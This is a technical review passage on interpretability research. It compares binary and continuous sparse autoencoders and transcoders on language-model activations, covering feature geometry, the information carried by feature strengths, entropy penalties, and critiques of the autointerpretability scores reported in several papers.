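The directions of on/off features can form a circle if the features are correlated in the right way. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small autoencoder to compress 10,000 on/off inputs, each indicating whether a particular word appears in a chunk of Wikipedia text. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, although no input had a graded strength. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and months that often appear together can help reconstruct each other if their directions are similar. A linear decoder could still recover the separate months, accounting for 98 percent of their variance. When the autoencoder had more dimensions, the months' directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

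This shows that a circle alone does not establish an irreducible feature, but not that language models form their circles in the same way. Prieto and colleagues also give cases where a graded quantity is the better explanation. They trained a small network to judge the relative position of two US cities, for example whether one is north-west of the other. A linear probe on the network's representation could read the coordinates of cities the probe had not been trained on. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them lowered it to 22 percent. No pair of cities occurred more than once in the data, so correlations between cities cannot explain why the network represents their coordinates. A binary code would have to approximate these coordinates with a grid.

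For weekdays, recent evidence favours separate states. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Bhalla and colleagues, however, had seen smooth changes when they moved an activation from Wednesday to Thursday. Gupta and colleagues attribute a similar result in other work to intervening close to the output, where changes in the activation affect predictions fairly directly.

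Gupta and colleagues also examined whether the positions between days represent anything. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift, but it was at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

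When a prompt was uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to one day's direction but moved towards the centre of the circle, so these prompts did not fill the gaps between days either. When the two days were equally likely, the activation was 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the prompt was certain.

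One on/off entry per day would therefore preserve the day but lose the model's apparent confidence in it. This result is only a correlation, and a stronger test would change the distance from the centre and check whether the model becomes less certain. For character counts, Gurnee and colleagues similarly treat the position on the curve as the model's estimate and the size of the activation within the six dimensions as its confidence. Weekdays are also an easy case for the discrete view because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

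### Classifying texts without strengths

For many classification tasks, features' strengths seem to add little. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) used public SAEs for Gemma 2 to detect toxic text, jailbreaks and other properties. For each text, they summed each latent's strength over all tokens, then recorded a 1 if the sum was greater than 1 and a 0 otherwise. They trained a logistic regression classifier on these bits.

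A classifier using the bits did about as well as the best version that kept strengths. It also generally beat classifiers using word frequencies or the raw activation at the last token. Keeping the strengths of only the strongest latents on each token sometimes gave slightly better results, and converting those strengths to bits could make the results worse.

The advantage over raw activations is less certain. The SAE classifier used every token in the text and the raw classifier used only the last one, which may explain some of the gain. On toxicity detection in several languages, Gallifant and colleagues report macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) for two models, three layers and two versions of the test data. Both methods average 0.769 across these twelve settings. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE latents with raw activations on many more datasets and found that the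 raw activations did better.

The rule doesn't fully remove the effect of strength, since a latent can pass the threshold by firing strongly once or weakly many times. Predicting a yes-or-no label is also an easy test, because the label contains at most one bit, while the on/off pattern for a single token can carry hundreds of bits.

Discarding feature strengths may do more harm when a task requires a number. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) studies layers that expand their input into many more units and keep only k of them active. Recording only which units were active lowered classification accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points, but when the task was to predict a quantity, removing the strengths always made predictions worse. This contrast fits the evidence from counting, although these layers were not SAEs on language models.

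### Rounding strengths instead of removing them

There are many options between an 8-bit strength and no strength at all. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way to send activations to someone else in as few bits as possible. With k active latents out of r, and B bits for each strength, one token needs at most about

k(B + log₂ r) bits.

A public SAE for GPT-2 has 65 active latents out of 25,000. At 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token, including 455 for the strengths. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, though the SAE loses 7 percent of the variance. The formula overstates the number of bits needed because it includes bits for the order of the active latents, which the receiver doesn't need. For the SAE with 32 active latents at the start of this section,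 it gives 704 bits instead of 586.

The 7 bits are an assumption, but Ayonrinde and colleagues also measured how much precision SAEs needed on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Rounding each strength to about 5 bits changed the squared error by only 0.0001, against a target of 0.015. If 5 bits were also enough for the SAE with 32 active latents, the strengths would add 160 bits instead of 256, and a binary code could match the total with about 51 active entries instead of 63. The result supports coarser strengths but not on/off ones, since 5 bits still distinguish 32 levels. A language model might also need a different precision.

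Counting bits also changes which on/off features look best. Suppose two independent features are each on for 10 percent of tokens. A code could have one entry for each feature, or three entries for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-entry code has fewer active entries on average, 0.19 instead of 0.20, so it scores better on a sparsity objective. But if each entry is encoded separately, it takes 0.954 bits per token, compared with 0.938 for the two-entry code. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the three-entry code becomes shorter when the features occur together often enough.

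### Two explanations for weak firing

Many SAE latents make sense only where they fire strongly. A latent for dogs, for example, might also fire weakly on passages with no obvious connection to dogs. There are two ways to explain this.

Weak firing may be noise from the interference between overlapping features, which Shi and colleagues discuss. In a layer with 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.036. If 32 features are active at strength 1, reading along the direction of an absent feature typically picks up interference of about 0.036 × √32, or 0.2.

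If each feature is present on one token in 512, values above 0.4 come from interference about 12 times as often as from the feature itself, while values above 0.8 come from the feature about 50 times as often as from interference. A trained encoder can remove some of this interference, but even in this simple model, latents are reliable only when they fire strongly. If interference fully explains why weak activations are less reliable, a binary code with a high threshold would lose little information.

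The other explanation is that weak firing carries information that people cannot name. This concern led Quirke and colleagues to train binary codes from the start. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* reports that its binary code lost no more information than the baselines, which would be surprising if firing strength were essential.

Weak firing can be meaningful, as it is in the counting features. A feature for counts from 35 to 55 fires weakly near the ends of its range, where its strength relative to the neighboring feature's helps determine the count. Someone who looked at this feature alone could easily mistake its weak firing for noise.

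Standard interpretability scores can't show whether a feature's strength carries information, because they mostly ignore strength. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested scoring methods on 80 synthetic features. Each feature had one correct explanation and one that swapped the conditions for strong and moderate firing. A method that kept the strengths scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features, and one that sorted strengths into discrete levels did so for 67. Methods that checked only whether the feature fired did so for at most 22, since both explanations predict firing on the same inputs.

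A more direct test is to set every strength below a threshold to zero, put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how well the network predicts the next token. If weak firing is noise, the predictions should stay about the same or improve. If they get worse, the network was using something in the weak firing, whether or not anyone can describe it. Any change to an activation can harm predictions, so the experimenter should compare the result with random changes of the same size.

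## Binary and continuous sparse coders trained side by side

The closest thing to a controlled test of binary codes is a September 2025 study by Quirke and colleagues. They trained binary and continuous models on the same language-model activations with the same number of active latents. They wanted to eliminate latents like one they found in a continuous model. In the top 70% of its activation range, it fired inside Python documentation strings, but in the bottom 30% it also fired on a variety of non-code text. A binary latent has no weak range, so it must either stay off for such text or fire at full strength.

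### The models and how they were trained

Most of the experiments use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. Quirke and colleagues used a variant called a skip-transcoder, which adds a direct linear path from input to output:

z = binarize(TopK(Wx + e))

ŷ = μ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zᵣdᵣ + Sx

Here x is the layer's input, ŷ is the predicted output, and S is the learned matrix for the direct path. Binarize turns every positive score into 1, and the continuous version leaves it out. Both versions have the direct path, so even the binary one passes on some graded information. Its prediction errors are therefore smaller than they would be with the on/off code alone.

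In the backward pass, a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) replaces the binarize step. Training was more stable when this sigmoid had a temperature of 2, which normally means dividing each score by 2 before applying the sigmoid. At a score of 4, this raises the slope from about 0.02 to about 0.05, so latents with scores far from zero can still learn.

Quirke and colleagues also tried Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and trains through a smooth approximation of choosing the largest one. It improved reconstruction but could make training unstable when used with TopK. They therefore replaced TopK with GroupMax, which divides the latents into k equal groups and keeps the highest score in each, so two features whose latents are in the same group can never be on together. With 131,072 latents and k = 32, each group has 4,096 latents, and the number of possible selections falls from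 about 2⁴²⁶ to 2³⁸⁴.

Binary SAEs had a more serious training problem. Almost all of their latents went unused when trained with Adam, a standard optimizer. Quirke and colleagues instead used schedule-free Signum, which uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient.

| | SmolLM2-135M | SmolLM2-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the language model | 135 million | 1.7 billion |
| Models compared | SAEs and skip-transcoders | skip-transcoders |
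| Active latents per token | 16, 32, 64 or 128 | 32 |
| Training runs per setting | 3 | 1 |
| Optimizer | Adam, but Signum for binary SAEs | Signum |

The SAE comparison therefore mixes the effect of binarization with the effect of the optimizer. The paper also describes unit-length dictionary directions as standard for SAEs and drops this constraint only for transcoders. If the binary SAEs kept it, every active latent would have to add a vector of the same length, which would severely limit them. The transcoder comparison is cleaner.

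### Better average scores but more frequent latents

Binary transcoders explained less variance than continuous ones. They also raised the language model's next-token loss more when Quirke and colleagues inserted the transcoders' predictions into the model, though the paper shows these losses only as plots. Some disadvantage is expected, because a binary code with the same k can carry far fewer bits.

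The two interpretability tests came from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). Both start from a written description of a latent, here based on 40 passages where it fires. In the detection test, a language model uses the description to predict whether the latent fires anywhere in each of several other passages. In the fuzzing test, the model predicts whether highlighted tokens fit the description.

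Paulo and colleagues prefer yes-or-no tests partly because they expect an on/off prediction to capture most of a sparse latent's variance. Sparsity alone does not guarantee this. For a rare latent, the best on/off prediction captures 1/(1 + c²) of the variance, where c is the standard deviation of the latent's nonzero strengths divided by their mean. This is 80 percent if c is 0.5 and 50 percent if c is 1.

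Each test used 50 passages where the latent fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't. Quirke and colleagues report the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

They chose F1 because latents are off much more often than on, but the balanced test removes this imbalance. A description with a 90 percent hit rate and a 10 percent false alarm rate gets an F1 of 0.9 on the balanced test. If the latent fires in only one passage in a thousand, the same description would get about 0.02 on ordinary text. The balanced test also makes middling scores look better than they are, since answering "yes" every time gives 0.67.

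On the smaller model, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on the average fuzzing score at every layer and sparsity level shown. When Quirke and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fires, as Smith and colleagues recommend, binary transcoders often scored lower. Quirke and colleagues describe the overall advantage of continuous models as slight.

The two averages can differ a lot. Suppose 99 latents each fire on one token in a thousand and score 0.9, while one latent fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.3. The ordinary average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.40. The weighted average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from those active on a typical token.

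At layer 9, the most frequent binary latent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous latent fired on more than 10 percent. Binary latents that fired very often tended to have low interpretability scores.

The test may explain part of this. Even a latent with a 1 percent chance of firing on each token, independently of the others, would appear in about 92 percent of 256-token passages, the length used for writing descriptions. If the test passages were that long, the negative examples for a very frequent latent would have to come from unusual text. But the example in the paper also looks meaningless to a human reader, so the test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

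Quirke and colleagues suggest that these frequently active latents hold the information that a continuous model keeps in weak activations. They do not recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes.

### The larger model gives a different answer

The paper's appendix contains results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model that do not fit this conclusion. The scores are averages over four layers:

| Test | Binary transcoder | Continuous transcoder | Difference |
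|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 | +0.101 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 | +0.169 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 | +0.143 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 | +0.032 |

The binary transcoder does better than the continuous one on all four measures. If frequent, uninterpretable latents cancelled out its advantage, weighting should have lowered its scores more than the continuous transcoder's. This happened with detection, where the binary score fell by 0.137 and the continuous score didn't change, but with fuzzing the continuous score fell more.

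This result is limited evidence because it comes from one training run and the continuous transcoder was a weak baseline. The transcoder's average detection score of 0.670 is almost exactly what a scorer would get by always answering "yes". That average could include both good and bad latents, but a better-trained continuous model might have closed much of the gap.

A small sample can also miss the latents that most affect a weighted score. Quirke and colleagues scored 100 latents per layer, but each transcoder has 131,072 (64 for each of the model's 2,048 activation dimensions). If 50 of these fired extremely often, a random sample of 100 would miss all 50 about 96 percent of the time. The paper gives no firing rates for this model, so it isn't clear whether there were few such latents or the sample missed them.

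The optimizer may also partly explain the frequent latents. The larger transcoders used Signum, while the smaller ones used Adam. Training the smaller transcoders with Signum would test this.

Later research gives a reason to trust detection more than fuzzing. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between latents. When they changed only the wording of the descriptions, this share was 82 to 93 percent for detection but 24 to 27 percent for fuzzing.

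Averages over many latents were steadier than individual scores, and Quirke and colleagues used the same procedure for both types of model, so the large differences they found in average score are still informative. But frequency weighting makes an average depend on fewer latents, and the binary transcoder led by only 0.032 on weighted detection, a difference too small for one training run to establish. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only continuous SAEs, so their work doesn't show whether scores for binary latents are equally unstable.

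Fuzzing has another weakness, which could affect binary and continuous latents differently. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied the version used by Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring latents. Its positive examples highlight only tokens where the latent reaches at least 30 percent of its maximum in the passage. Its negative examples usually have more highlights, because their number is set to the average number of active tokens in the positive examples. A rule that counted highlights, and was given the number in the negative examples, got 97 percent balanced accuracy without using the descriptions, compared with 84 percent for language-model scorers.

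A binary latent is always at its maximum when it fires, so all its active tokens would be highlighted and the two counts would be much closer. If Quirke and colleagues' test worked this way, a scorer that used the clue would favour continuous models. That probably didn't happen, because Chen found that removing the clue changed a Llama 3.1 scorer's accuracy by only 0.001, and Quirke and colleagues also used Llama 3.1.

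### Sparse probing favours binary codes at most layers

Quirke and colleagues also ran sparse probing on the smaller model with k = 32, before and after fine-tuning the transcoders. The fine-tuning trained each transcoder to keep the language model's next-token predictions close to the original ones. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard errors:

| Transcoder | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 18 | Layer 27 |
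|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 69.4 ± 1.7 | 60.3 ± 0.4 | 64.7 ± 2.1 | 74.7 ± 0.6 |
| Binary | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 66.9 ± 3.5 | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 76.4 ± 0.8 |
| Binary with GroupMax | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 0.2 | 68.7 ± 1.2 | 76.8 ± 0.2 |
| Continuous, fine-tuned | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 60.4 ± 0.7 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 74.5 ± 0.5 |
| Binary, fine-tuned | 64.0 ± 0.5 | 67.8 ± 1.5 | 68.9 ± 0.9 | 77.3 ± 0.4 |

The paper's table doesn't show the reversal described in its text, which is that binary models did worse than continuous ones before fine-tuning and better afterwards. Both before and after fine-tuning, the ordinary binary transcoder was ahead of the continuous one at layers 9, 18 and 27 and behind it at layer 0. Its average over the four layers was 69.0 before fine-tuning and 69.5 afterwards, compared with 67.3 and 67.6 for the continuous transcoder.

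Before fine-tuning, the differences at individual layers are at most about two standard errors, so none is convincing alone. After fine-tuning, the binary transcoder leads by more than four standard errors at layers 9 and 27. With only three runs, the standard errors are uncertain too.

GroupMax did at least as well as the continuous transcoder at every layer, although its lead at layer 0 was only 0.1. The paper is unclear about whether the GroupMax scores come from before or after fine-tuning, but they are higher than both sets of continuous scores. GroupMax removes most of the binary code's disadvantage at layer 0, so the disadvantage may come more from the training method than from on/off values.

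These results are better evidence for binary codes than the paper's conclusion suggests, because they come from three runs and the test doesn't depend on written descriptions. However, they measure only how well latents identify concepts that researchers chose, and an on/off code may have an advantage when the label is also yes or no.

### A perfect score that hides missed cases

One binary latent scored perfectly on both interpretability tests. Its description was about the verb "search" and its variants in contexts of looking for something, and it fired on words such as "searching", "looking" and "quest". But when Quirke and colleagues read the passages closely, they found several places where it didn't fire on these words.

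The tests missed this because they used random passages as negative examples. Suppose one passage in 200 contains a search-related word but doesn't activate the latent. A random set of 50 negative passages would include no such passage about 78 percent of the time. If the latent misses a word but fires elsewhere in the same passage, the detection score doesn't drop either, because the correct answer for that passage is still "yes".

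TopK may cause some of these misses, because it keeps a latent off whenever k others score higher. In a continuous model, a latent near the cutoff often has a low strength, so losing it makes little difference, but a binary latent drops from full strength to zero.

Continuous SAEs also have latents that miss cases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages where a latent fires, asked it to write similar ones, and measured how often the latent fired on the new passages. This test is more direct because it doesn't need a description of the latent. They tested an SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

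Poor imitations by the language model don't seem to explain these failures. Human judges rated 79 percent of the imitations on which the latents failed to fire as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of real passages on which the latents did fire.

Running this test on binary and continuous transcoders would show which type misses more cases. Harder negative examples would also improve the usual tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by choosing passages where a latent is off but another latent with a similar dictionary direction is on. Other work, such as *DECODE* (2026), still uses random negatives.

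The "search" latent shows that even a perfect score is weak evidence that a latent represents the whole concept. It doesn't show that the binary models' higher scores are wrong, because the continuous models were scored on the same tests.

### Whether polysemanticity can be eliminated

The frequent latents lead Quirke and colleagues to suspect that polysemanticity can't be eliminated from neural activations, though they say they can't prove it. They tried to remove one source of it, weak activations, and found that polysemanticity came back in another form. If they are right, trying to break activations down completely into interpretable features is misguided. They compare this to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's view that the mind is holistic and not built from logical atoms.

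The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A binary code can need latents that fire often and look meaningless even when the network's own features have simple meanings. Suppose the network uses a single direction to represent a word's position in a sentence, from 0 to 7. A binary code could represent the position exactly using three latents with vectors of length 4, 2 and 1 in that direction. If all positions are equally common, each latent fires on half of all tokens. The latent with length 1 fires on positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, which would look almost random to someone reading the text. The on/off code would be causing the problem, since one graded latent could represent the position clearly.

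Language models seem to represent position in this graded way. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens in continuous SAEs, mostly on Gemma 2 2B. Some tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others tracked parts of speech or helped control how uncertain the model's next-token predictions were. Gao and colleagues had already found that the two most frequent latents in their GPT-2 SAEs, active on about 40 and 35 percent of tokens, fired more strongly later in the text.

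Sun and colleagues also tested whether frequent latents are an artifact of SAE training. They removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no frequent latents, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the activations. But they could explain fewer than half of the frequent latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features, so it is unclear how many are meaningful.

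Frequent latents can also be hard to interpret outside language models. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in continuous SAEs on a protein model, almost no latents in a high-frequency band were clearly interpretable.

It is therefore a little surprising that the continuous transcoder of Quirke and colleagues had no latents at layer 9 that fired more than 10 percent of the time. Its direct linear path may have handled signals that would otherwise need frequently firing latents. The binary transcoder had the same path, so this wouldn't explain the difference between the two, but the difference could be smaller in ordinary SAEs, which lack this path.

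Quirke and colleagues also checked whether uninterpretable latents affect the language model's predictions. They sorted the latents of a binary transcoder by fuzzing score, split them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and set one group at a time to zero. Zeroing almost any group raised the loss by a similar amount, except for two groups with very high scores, which raised it more. Per activation, low-scoring latents were about as important as most others.

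This fits the idea that frequent latents hold information the model needs. However, zeroing a latent that is usually on also shifts the average activation, which can raise the loss even if the latent's timing carries no information. Replacing the latent with its average value would separate these two effects. To test directly whether information moved, one could check whether the frequent binary latents can predict the weak strengths in a continuous transcoder trained on the same data.

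Another way to test the claim is to penalize frequent firing. To remove frequent latents from continuous SAEs, Smith and colleagues added a penalty term that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. If the penalty becomes strong at a firing rate of around 10 percent, a latent that fires on half of all tokens is penalized about six times as much as under the usual sparsity penalty. The penalized SAEs tended to have better frequency-weighted interpretability scores than SAEs of the same type without the extra term.

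Quirke and colleagues mention this work but say that its authors did not find the approach particularly promising. The results were more encouraging than that, although Smith and colleagues weren't sure that frequent latents should be removed. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* uses an entropy penalty to discourage frequent latents in a binary code. If such a penalty could remove frequent latents from a binary transcoder without greatly increasing the loss or lowering the scores of other latents, interpretability would not require them.

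As future work, Quirke and colleagues suggest combining binary and continuous latents in one model and learning the number of each during training. A latent for position could then take graded values, while one for search-related words could be either on or off.

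## Entropy-penalized binary autoencoders and codebooks

Quirke and colleagues fixed the number of latents that are on for each token, and some of their binary latents fired on more than half of all tokens. The autoencoder in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, September 2025, revised February 2026) can turn on any number of latents for a token. Its training instead penalizes the entropy of the code, which measures how unpredictable the latents are across a batch of tokens.

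### The entropy and covariance penalties

A step function turns each latent's score into 0 if it is negative and 1 otherwise. For each batch of 512 activations, training minimizes

average of ‖x − x̂‖ + 10⁻⁷H + 10⁻⁷C.

H is the sum of the latents' entropies. If latent i is on for a share pᵢ of the batch, its entropy is

−pᵢ log₂ pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) log₂(1 − pᵢ).

A latent's entropy is 1 bit if it is on half the time and 0 if it never changes. H, the sum of these entropies, equals the entropy of the whole code only if the latents are independent, and otherwise it is too high. Penalizing C, the sum of the absolute covariances between all pairs of latents, pushes them towards independence but can't guarantee it. For example, if two latents behave like independent fair coin flips and a third is on when exactly one of them is, every pair is uncorrelated and H is 3 bits, but the entropy of the whole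 code is only 2 bits.

The paper's equation for H leaves out the second half of the binary entropy formula, and its appendix refers back to the same equation. For r fair coin flips, the printed version gives r/2 bits instead of r. The paper's synthetic results match r, so the software probably uses the full formula. The full formula gives a penalty of 0.47 bits both for a latent that is on for 10 percent of tokens and for one that is on for 90 percent, while the printed version gives 0.33 and 0.14 bits. Under either version, a latent that is almost always on adds very little to the penalty, whereas the penalty that Smith and colleagues tried discourages frequent firing.

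The covariance penalty may discourage frequent firing more than the entropy penalty does. Suppose 8,192 latents fire independently, each on 1 percent of tokens. Their entropies total about 660 bits, which adds 0.00007 to the loss. In a batch of 512, chance alone produces small covariances whose absolute values total roughly 13,000, which adds 0.0013 to the loss. These chance covariances grow as latents fire more often, up to a firing rate of 50 percent.

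The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, as in the binary transcoders. The paper gives this slope as x(1 − x), which is negative for scores above 1. The intended formula is presumably σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), where σ is the sigmoid. The entropy penalty starts only after the first quarter of training.

### Independent bits on perpendicular directions

To check the entropy estimate, Cho and colleagues chose r perpendicular unit directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. For each sample, they flipped a fair coin for every direction and added up the directions whose coins came up heads, so the true entropy is r bits. The estimates closely matched r for the values tested, up to 512, and for every dictionary size tested. Without the two penalties, the estimates were higher but still roughly followed r.

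The test contains no superposition, since the directions never overlap and there are at most a quarter as many features as dimensions. It also measures entropy rather than whether each latent matches a planted direction. The uniqueness theorems of Kueng and Tropp and of Luh partly address this. For r = 256, random codes need about 32,900 samples for uniqueness, and the test had 65,536. An exact code with only r varying latents would therefore almost certainly consist of the planted features or their complements, although binary codes are easiest to identify in this setting.

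Cho and colleagues then estimated the entropy of activations in Llama 3.2 1B. The entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens, then levelled off at a higher value in deeper layers. They interpret this plateau as a limit on how much context each layer can hold. The estimates stayed below 700 bits, but they depend heavily on the assumption that latents are independent. A sample of 262,144 activations contains at most 2¹⁸ different codes, or 18 bits of joint entropy, so any larger figure comes from adding up the entropies of individual latents as if they were independent, which is not correct for language.

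### How burstiness replaces strength

To interpret an SAE, researchers often look at the latents that fire most strongly on each token. A binary code has no strengths to rank, so Cho and colleagues use what they call burstiness:

log₂|z − p|

Here z is the latent's value on this token, 0 or 1, and p is its average value. A latent that is on for 1 percent of tokens has a burstiness of −0.01 when on and −6.6 when off. Ranking latents by burstiness gives the same order as ranking them by how surprising their values are.

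Burstiness doesn't restore the information lost in binarization, because a latent has the same burstiness on every token where it is on. It also treats on and off alike, so a latent that is on for 90 percent of tokens ranks highest on the tokens where it is off, and its description would be based on those tokens.

The scoring method, called ComSem, has three steps:

1. Take 8,192 tokens from books and record the ten highest-ranking latents for each token.
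2. For each latent with enough recorded tokens, ask a language model what five of them have in common.
3. Ask a language model whether the description fits up to eight other tokens recorded for the latent. The share of "yes" answers is the score.

All the test tokens come from the latent's own list, so the score can't detect false alarms. A latent that fires on only a few adverbs could get a perfect score for the description "adverbs". The instruction for the model to avoid very general descriptions only partly solves this problem.

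### More active latents, lower average scores

The table compares the binary autoencoder with a TopK SAE that has the same number of latents and uses 15 of them per token. A latent counts as "active" here if it reached the top ten on enough tokens to be scored. The scores come from GPT-4.1 mini.

| Llama 3.2 model and layer | Binary: active latents | Binary: average score | TopK: active latents | TopK: average score | Binary: count × score | TopK: count × score |
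|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, layer 5 | 3,012 | 0.422 | 3,531 | 0.439 | 1,271 | 1,550 |
| 1B, layer 9 | 4,675 | 0.370 | 3,179 | 0.450 | 1,730 | 1,431 |
| 1B, layer 11 | 5,464 | 0.360 | 3,417 | 0.440 | 1,967 | 1,503 |
| 1B, layer 14 | 6,120 | 0.324 | 2,702 | 0.389 | 1,983 | 1,051 |
| 3B, layer 20 | 9,308 | 0.308 | 3,234 | 0.402 | 2,867 | 1,300 |

Multiplying the count by the average score gives the sum of all the latents' scores. The binary autoencoder has a higher sum than the TopK SAE in four settings and a lower one at layer 5 of the smaller model. Its average score is lower in all five settings. Scores from the larger GPT-4.1 show the same pattern.

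Cho and colleagues argue that the averages are lower because their autoencoder also finds features that are harder to describe. In one of their examples, which supports this, a latent fired on the word piece "em" in "trembled" and in "lem me". The language model described the latent as being about trembling, and it scored zero, although the tokens share a spelling.

Their other evidence is weaker. In a two-dimensional plot of activations, the tokens for three high-scoring latents formed clusters, while those for three low-scoring latents were scattered. They conclude that the low-scoring features lie in finer structure, but tokens for a meaningless latent would be scattered too. Switching off the low-scoring latents, or checking whether they reappear with another random seed, would be a better test.

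Cho and colleagues also report that the binary autoencoder has the best average score once they ignore its low-scoring latents. At layer 11, its best 3,500 latents average 0.574 with GPT-4.1, compared with 0.452 for the TopK SAE. But this comparison removes low-scoring latents only from the binary autoencoder. The TopK SAE's 2,684 latents with scores above zero average 0.575, so in a fairer comparison the binary autoencoder has about 30 percent more latents with a similar average score. In the 3B model, the binary autoencoder has 5,700 latents averaging 0.544, and the TopK SAE has 2,508 averaging 0.548.

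Part of this lead in numbers may come from the ranking. Each token fills ten places. Burstiness favours rare latents, which spreads the places over more latents and raises the number that are active, while ranking by strength lets a few large-valued latents take many places. Burstiness also hides frequent latents, because a latent that is on half the time always ranks below any rare latent that is on. The ranking can change the count a lot. When Cho and colleagues rescaled the latents of an SAE with an L1 penalty to a common mean and spread, the number of active ones rose from 1,914 to 3,161 at layer 9 but fell from 2,065 to 744 at layer 11. They did not report results for a rescaled TopK SAE.

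They also cite the dictionary vectors' much larger covariance as evidence that the binary features are more diverse. But doubling every vector's length would quadruple the covariance without changing any direction. A binary dictionary has to store each feature's size in the length of its vector, so the larger covariance is weak evidence of diversity.

The binary autoencoder's reconstruction error was 25 to 100 percent higher than the TopK SAE's in every setting, although Cho and colleagues report no significant difference from the baselines overall. In a separate compression test on the 1B model, the average cosine similarity between original and rebuilt activations was only 0.68 to 0.82 with the standard penalties. The compression stores every latent that differs from its usual state, which is enough to recover the full binary code, so the errors come from the autoencoder itself.

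### Merging bits into graded values

The binary autoencoder differs from the TopK SAE in its on/off values, its two new penalties, its lack of a fixed number of active latents and the ranking used for scoring. A higher count therefore can't be credited to any one of these differences. A fuller experiment would add the penalties to a continuous SAE and also train the binary model without them.

An extension of the binary autoencoder gives a partial answer. It combines each group of C bits into one number between 0 and 1, in the way binary digits form a whole number, and the decoder multiplies a dictionary vector by that number. Two bits allow four levels of strength and four bits allow sixteen. The dictionary keeps its size, and the penalties still apply to the separate bits. At layer 11 of the 1B model, the results were:

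| Bits per latent | Reconstruction error | Active latents | Average score | Count × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 0.360 | 1,967 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 0.371 | 1,556 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 0.391 | 1,182 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 0.376 | 1,068 |
| TopK SAE | 0.008 | 3,417 | 0.440 | 1,503 |

With two bits, both the error and the sum of scores are close to the TopK SAE's. With three or four, the model reconstructs better than the TopK SAE but has fewer active latents and a lower average score. Cho and colleagues say the extension is still superior to the SAE baseline. All three multi-bit versions beat the SAE with an L1 penalty, which has 2,065 active latents with an average score of 0.232, but none matches the TopK SAE's average score.

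The lead in active latents disappears when the latents regain graded strengths, even though the penalties remain. This suggests that much of the lead came from on/off values. Cho and colleagues explain that the binary code may divide one graded feature among several latents, in which case some of the extra latents are levels of the same feature rather than new features. However, the scoring also changed from burstiness to the combined values, which could also have contributed to the difference.

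Cho and colleagues also tested whether the dictionary could steer the model, using one task at one layer. They averaged the binary codes for movie-review prompts with eight worked examples and for prompts with none, kept the 256 latents whose averages differed most, and decoded the differences into a vector. Adding this vector to the activations for prompts without examples improved accuracy more than adding vectors built from SAEs did. Because averages of on/off values are fractions, the steering vector combined the dictionary entries in graded amounts.

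### Codebooks inside a language model

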